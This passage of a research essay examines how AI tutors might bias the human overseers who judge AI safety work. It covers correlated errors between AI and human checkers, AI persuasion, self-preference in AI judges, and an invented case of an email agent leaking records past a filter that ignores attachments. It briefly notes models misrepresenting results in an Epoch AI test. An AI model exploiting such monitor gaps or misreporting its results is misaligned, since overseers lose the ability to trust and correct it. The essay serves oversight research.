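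The AI agents' reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but gave them about the same weight as a lot of minor complaints. An AI tutor that reviews work this way could teach a student to list problems thoroughly without teaching them which one is serious enough to reject the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults they describe are basic, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the Claude agents did not misrepresent their results. They began with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

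Newer models may do better, but together these four studies suggest that AI's research taste is most reliable when a quick, trustworthy score keeps correcting it. An overseer will often have to judge work that has no such score.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" work has a clear score to improve, such as the rate of false answers. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what it means, but further experiments can settle many of their disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, people can only think about the question and argue, because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much.

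People have a good record of judging empirical work and a fairly poor record of judging conceptual work, where experts can disagree for generations. Carlsmith thinks a safety argument is always at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different sorts of evidence into a single judgement of risk. He is still cautiously optimistic. Much of the most urgent safety research is empirical, and he argues that AI could do a great deal of it and use the results to improve the methods for judging the rest.

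One could object that ordinary science also requires conceptual judgement, since any experiment can rest on a hidden assumption about what it measures. People can usually check an assumption that an AI points out, but when the AI reports no problems, they can't easily confirm that it hasn't missed one. Similarly, a learner can't easily notice what a tutor leaves out.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026; unrelated to TasteVal) provides some direct evidence of how AI's taste in safety research compares with experts' taste. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the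 time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and guessing could explain the results of almost all the models.

The human judgments are an uncertain standard. Before the discussions, and with unclear cases included, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The discussions also let people correct misreadings, a chance the models didn't have. The result still suggests that a learner who adopted a model's taste in safety proposals would often disagree with experienced people, but it doesn't prove that the researchers were right and the models wrong.

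Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. This implies that it was right on only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference hints at the reason. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well each proposal answers the question it was given, and a proposal can answer its question closely without being worth doing.

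### Convincing but wrong

Some alignment researchers worry that AI will get better at sounding right faster than it gets better at being right. Training that rewards answers people approve of could cause this, because people approve of what convinces them. Mistakes that show up quickly will still get fixed. If an AI edits training code and the code crashes, a programmer finds out within minutes. But a wrong assumption about how a future system will behave may go unnoticed until someone builds that system. An AI could therefore do very well on everything people can test and badly on questions just beyond that, while writing about both with the same confidence.

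The harm a weak AI does depends on how it fails. One that answers "I don't know" does less harm than one that gives a persuasive wrong answer, particularly if its readers learned what a good answer looks like from a similar AI. This matters even though, as a sceptic could fairly point out, an AI whose answers are wrong is just a weak AI, and people can believe in bad safety plans without its help.

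People are not very good at resisting persuasive AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a revised version of their persuasion study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, could change people's views on British policy questions in short text conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters.

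How persuasive a speaker was depended strongly on how many factual claims they made. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the best-prepared debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could also barely tell which speakers were unreliable. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the speaker had made things up.

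The study also tested whether people could learn from the AI that had beaten them, as Go players have. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation and wrote messages that were 19% longer. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. So the experts picked up some of the AI's habits, but there is no clear evidence that those habits made them better at the task.

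The listeners in these experiments were members of the public in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody had asked them to check anything. An overseer would have more time, more expertise and a reason to be suspicious. AI's influence had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. But an overseer who approves a system because of a persuasive argument may be unable to reverse the approval later.

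### A tidy argument with a gap

The following safety argument is invented. It concerns an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can read the company's records.

> The agent can send information out of the company only by email, either in the text or as an attachment. A filter scans every email before it leaves. We tested the filter on 500 emails with customer records pasted into the text, and it stopped 495 of them. In three months of supervised use, the filter has stopped none of the agent's emails. Our test may not have included every kind of record, and the filter could become less accurate over time, so we will repeat the test every quarter. We conclude that the risk of a serious leak is low.

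The argument is clear and orderly. It includes an explanation of how a leak could happen, a reported success rate of 99%, two acknowledged limitations, a proposal for dealing with them and a moderate conclusion. A reader who has learned to reward those features would give it high marks.

But nobody tested the filter on attachments. If it can't read them, the agent could send out the entire customer database in one file, and the 99% figure would be irrelevant. The caveat about kinds of record makes this gap harder to notice, because it suggests that the writers have already considered what their test left out.

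The three quiet months aren't evidence against leaks through attachments either. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is leaking records this way. If the filter can't read attachments and never raises false alarms, it will stop nothing whether or not the agent is leaking, so the overseer should still think the chance is 10% afterward.

A colleague might object: "You only tested the text. What about attachments? And the three months prove nothing." This reply is abrupt and contains no new data and no praise for the argument. A reader who judges by form might rate it below the argument it refutes.

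To find the gap, a reader has to list the routes by which information could get out and check which evidence covers each one. There are two routes here, and the evidence covers only the first. An AI tutor could teach this method well, and many models would probably spot this gap if asked to look for it. This case is easy because the argument's first sentence names both routes. A real safety argument could be a hundred pages long, and the route that matters might be one that neither its authors nor the overseer's tutor has thought of.

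## How to train overseers with AI and keep their judgement independent

A second checker helps only when it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose an overseer and an AI checker each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of research papers. If their misses are independent, 4% of the flaws will get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. When two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

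p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. In the example, they are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, for a total of 0.12.

Training can therefore improve an overseer and still weaken oversight. Suppose an untrained overseer and an AI checker each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. Both miss the same flaw 7.2% of the time. An AI tutor then halves the overseer's misses to 10%, but it also trains the overseer to check for the same things as the AI, so the correlation rises to 0.6. Now 9.2% of flaws get past both, because the AI also misses nearly all the flaws that the overseer still misses.

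### What a human checker adds

People and models seem to make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 questions, many about whether, for example, a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The contrast was larger in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence. Four models tended to be right about the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people.

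AI help seems to reduce this advantage. When Sonnet gave people three possible answers with reasons, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of questions that both people and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change. People could also see the answers while they judged, so the result isn't evidence about learning. Still, someone who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, and could miss it in the same way when evaluating an AI tutor.

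### Tutors from several model families

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so using tutors from several companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. After adjustment for accuracy, this figure was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

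A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model, either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Many developers also train their models on similar data or on other models' output.

Estimates of how much it helps to use models from different families vary with the task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models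 in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, which pairing different families doesn't reduce.

The overlap in misses between pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it would be better than choosing a tutor by brand. A training programme could give the candidate tutors and the AI checker the same flawed arguments, then pick an accurate tutor that misses different ones from the checker.

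If every trainee studies with the same three tutors, they may all pick up the same mixture of habits. Giving each trainee a different main tutor would do more to keep the overseers different from one another, though it wouldn't remove a blind spot that all three tutors share.

### Panels of judges

Several models could mark each exercise by majority vote. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, a five-family panel cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio from 1.78 to 1.29 and GPT-5's from about 20 to 4. The panel was stricter with Llama 4 Maverick's programs than with unrelated models', with a ratio of 0.48. On simple instructions, no judge's improvement was large enough to rule out chance.

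A panel also provides fewer independent judgements than its size suggests when its judges tend to make the same errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, a small version of checking a step in an argument. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6 independent ones.

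The panel did no better than its best member. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel slightly less independent. By the same measure, ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

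The panel's disagreements still helped identify less reliable verdicts. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A tutor could send the exercises that split the panel to a human expert, but the expert would never see the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

### Correcting the judge itself

Developers can also try to remove the bias from a single judge. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models choose between their own answers and others of about equal quality. Comparing the answers on one criterion at a time, instead of overall, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average and needed only a change to the prompt. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it judges. At best,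 this reversed 97% of the undeserved votes that the model gave its own news summaries.

In both studies, AI judges decided which answers were equal or better. If those judges favoured work typical of AI, neither study would have detected it, and a corrected tutor might still teach that preference.

Disguising the style of the work seems less promising. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that the benefit of swapping a few words disappeared when the researchers removed more of the differences in style. Perhaps the judge was responding to the content by then. None of these corrections would affect the examples a tutor writes or the topics it leaves out.

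### Exercises with known answers

Trainees can practise on work whose faults have been established without an AI judge. They might review a program before running its tests, or analyse simulated data where the teacher has chosen whether to include a real effect. A tutor that overrates work typical of AI then can't reward trainees for agreeing with its judgement.

The answer key has to come from a source other than the tutor. In Northcutt and colleagues' GRE tutoring trial, the AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answers. Students disputed about 11% of the maths answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor. Some of those students were surely wrong, but the tutor's own key is a poor way to determine which ones.

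Examples with known answers protect a trainee's judgement only if the trainee can't guess the answers from style, as they could if most of the sound examples were written in a typical AI style. Skill at reviewing code also may not carry over to safety arguments, where answer keys are scarcest.

Gorbett and colleagues test checkers without an answer key by asking each one about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two checkers accept the same 10 false claims out of 100, and both also accept the opposites of 6 of them. The test will expose those 6 shared mistakes but miss the other 4.

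A teacher could adapt this by showing a trainee a polished argument that a safeguard is adequate and, some weeks later, an equally polished argument that it isn't. This would catch a trainee who approves of anything well written, but not one who is consistently wrong.

### Errors planted in both styles

A teacher could break the link between style and soundness by preparing four versions of each argument. Two would be sound, one in a style typical of AI and one in a human style. The other two would contain the same planted error, again with one in each style. Over the whole course, trainees would then find that style doesn't help them decide which arguments to accept.

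The same exercises would measure each trainee's bias. A trainee who accepts 30% of the unsound arguments written in a typical AI style, but only 15% of those in a human style, has a preference for the AI style that an overall score would not show.

The four versions are hard to make because models often change a text's meaning when they rewrite it. An expert would have to check that each version still contains the original error and no new ones. If a model plants the errors, it will be limited to ones it can think of, and those are probably not the ones its students most need to practise spotting. It would help to use real failures as exercises, such as the entry in Anthropic's experiment that skipped the weak teacher and the Epoch AI write-ups that left out the repeated runs.

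Trainees may also get used to finding a flaw in every second argument and search less carefully when flaws are rare. No published trial seems to have tested whether planted errors keep AI-taught reviewers independent, so the case for using them rests mostly on reasoning.

### Practice material from human experts

The Navy's Digital Tutor got its standard of good work from human experts, and a language-model tutor could do the same. Experts would write the model answers and the marking criteria, and the AI would explain them and answer questions. This deals with two of the ways a tutor can pass on its taste: through the examples it writes and the criteria it drafts.

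Experts have limited time, but reviewing AI-written material takes less of it than writing the material themselves, and review may be enough in some cases. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 experienced tutors compare AI-written lesson plans and practice problems. In maths, students also tended to dispute fewer answers from the models whose problems the tutors preferred, which suggests that the tutors could recognise quality. Before reading an AI's plan, experts should list what an overseer needs to know, so that they can also catch omissions.

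Some human experts mark down prose that sounds like AI, so a course based only on their taste might teach overseers to reject good work.

### Warning the learner

A warning takes almost no effort. In the 2026 experiments by Vicente and Matute, it roughly halved the bias that people picked up from an AI and kept, but those people could check again for themselves. Research on human prejudice is less encouraging. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that told employees about their unconscious gender bias and gave them training. Their attitudes improved, but they were no more likely to select women as mentors.

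One explanation is that people need to know a bias's direction and size, and how to adjust for it. A general warning that AI tutors can be biased includes none of this. In their own experiment, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues gave some of the 99 participants figures on the participants' own bias, such as how often they had rated men and women as high-risk borrowers. The others were taught by an AI system that showed them their own criteria and suggested fairer ones. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced bias. That doesn't prove they work equally well, but it makes simple personal figures worth trying, and the exercises with planted errors would supply them.

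### The cost of using less AI

Each of these remedies takes time from people who are already scarce, and relying less on AI could mean slower training and fewer overseers. Northcutt and colleagues put human tutoring at $75 an hour, while one of their AI tutors produced statistically equivalent gains for about 7 cents a session.

Whether having more overseers makes up for their being less independent depends on whether they review the same work or divide it up. Suppose a lab can have either three overseers taught by people, with an error correlation of 0.2, or nine taught by AI, with an error correlation of 0.5. If they all review the same safety argument, then by the formula for panels the three are equivalent to 2.1 independent reviewers and the nine to only 1.8. But if nine arguments are waiting and each overseer has time for one, the group of nine can review them all, while the group of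 three can review only three.

Dividing the syllabus between AI tutors and human experts is probably the sensible compromise. AI tutors can teach statistics, programming and how models work, where mistakes are easier to detect. Human experts can then spend their limited hours teaching trainees to judge whether an argument is good enough, where an AI's preferences would do the most damage. A lab with very few experts might still have to use AI for both.

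### Learning gains with and without the tutor

The benefit of AI tutoring also varies considerably. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British science students with an AI tutor scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for students who revised as usual, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 31% of the students never took the final test, and more of these dropouts came from the comparison group. *One Click Away* reports a gain of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools. Practice on the same website without AI had produced similar gains. Nearly every student tried the AI tutor, but few discussed mathematics with it in any depth.

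For overseers, what people can do without the tutor matters more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The gain seemed to fade for students who had got the AI to write for them, but only 9% of the AI's users had done so, probably fewer than ten people.

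The essays are some of the only direct evidence on whether students pick up an AI's style. In the first session, the share of text that a detection program flagged as AI-written was 22 percentage points higher among students who could use AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without it, that difference had disappeared, although graders still rated the AI group's essays more highly. The students had apparently retained some knowledge but not the style. This is mildly reassuring, but people can admire a style without writing in it, and half an hour with a chatbot is very different from months with a tutor.

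Other studies suggest that how people use AI matters a lot. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment in which school students practised maths with a fairly unrestricted assistant, then did worse on an unaided exam than students who had never had AI. A version with safeguards reduced the harm but brought no clear gain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that, after ChatGPT came out, students did better on unsupervised maths word problems but worse in supervised tests.

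Lasting gains are harder to establish. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found only marginally significant gains on a delayed test, mostly on material the students had practised. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), a seven-week study, found that what students retained depended on how they practised afterwards.

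Evidence on professionals is thinner. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. They also mention software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library and then scored substantially worse on an unaided test. If beginners get the least lasting benefit, it might be better to introduce AI tutors after trainees have learned the basics from people.

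All of these trials measured knowledge or the quality of people's work. A trainee could improve on every measure and still become too lenient towards the kinds of arguments AI typically makes.

### An experiment that would test the warning

A direct test would randomly assign trainees to three groups with the same syllabus and hours. Human teachers would train one group to evaluate research. An AI tutor from the same model family as the work the trainees will later judge would teach the second group, and a tutor from a different family would teach the third. Several weeks after the course, all trainees would judge new arguments without AI help. These would include sound and unsound arguments in both AI-typical and human styles. Each trainee would see only one version of each argument and wouldn't know who wrote it.

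The researchers should first check that the tutors, acting as judges, favour AI-typical work. If the tutors don't have this bias, the trainees can't pick it up from them, and finding no bias in the trainees would mean little.

The main measure is how often trainees accept unsound arguments. Suppose every group accepts 20% of the unsound arguments written in a human style. The table shows what different acceptance rates for unsound arguments in an AI-typical style would mean.

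| Share of unsound AI-typical arguments accepted | Human teachers | Tutor from the same family | Tutor from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees learned to favour AI-typical work in general | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Trainees learned to favour one family's work | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Trainees learned neither preference | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Either of the first two outcomes would confirm the warning, but the second could be fixed simply by choosing a tutor from another family. If the AI-taught groups accepted 35% of the unsound arguments in both styles, they would have become more lenient in general, which would be a problem with a different cause.

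The sound arguments are included to detect the opposite bias. If the human-taught group rejects AI-typical arguments whether or not they are sound, the AI-taught groups will look lenient by comparison, even if their judgement is better.

To detect a rise in wrongful acceptance from 20% to 35%, the researchers would need about 138 people per group if each person made one judgement, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. Asking each person for more judgements reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. If those judgements have a correlation of 0.2, ten from one person give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and 39 people per group would be enough. Showing that the rise is specific to AI-typical arguments would take about 250 people per group if each judges one unsound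 argument in each style.

Refuting the warning is harder than confirming it, because a small study may find no significant difference even when there is a real one. The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a rise would matter. To rule out a rise of more than 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,000 independent judgements per group, or some 280 people making ten each.

That is more people than the field could supply, since only about 600 worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. Most participants would have to be graduate students or researchers from neighbouring fields. The study would also need several human teachers and more than one model from each family. Otherwise, a single teacher's habits could be mistaken for a difference between human and AI teaching.
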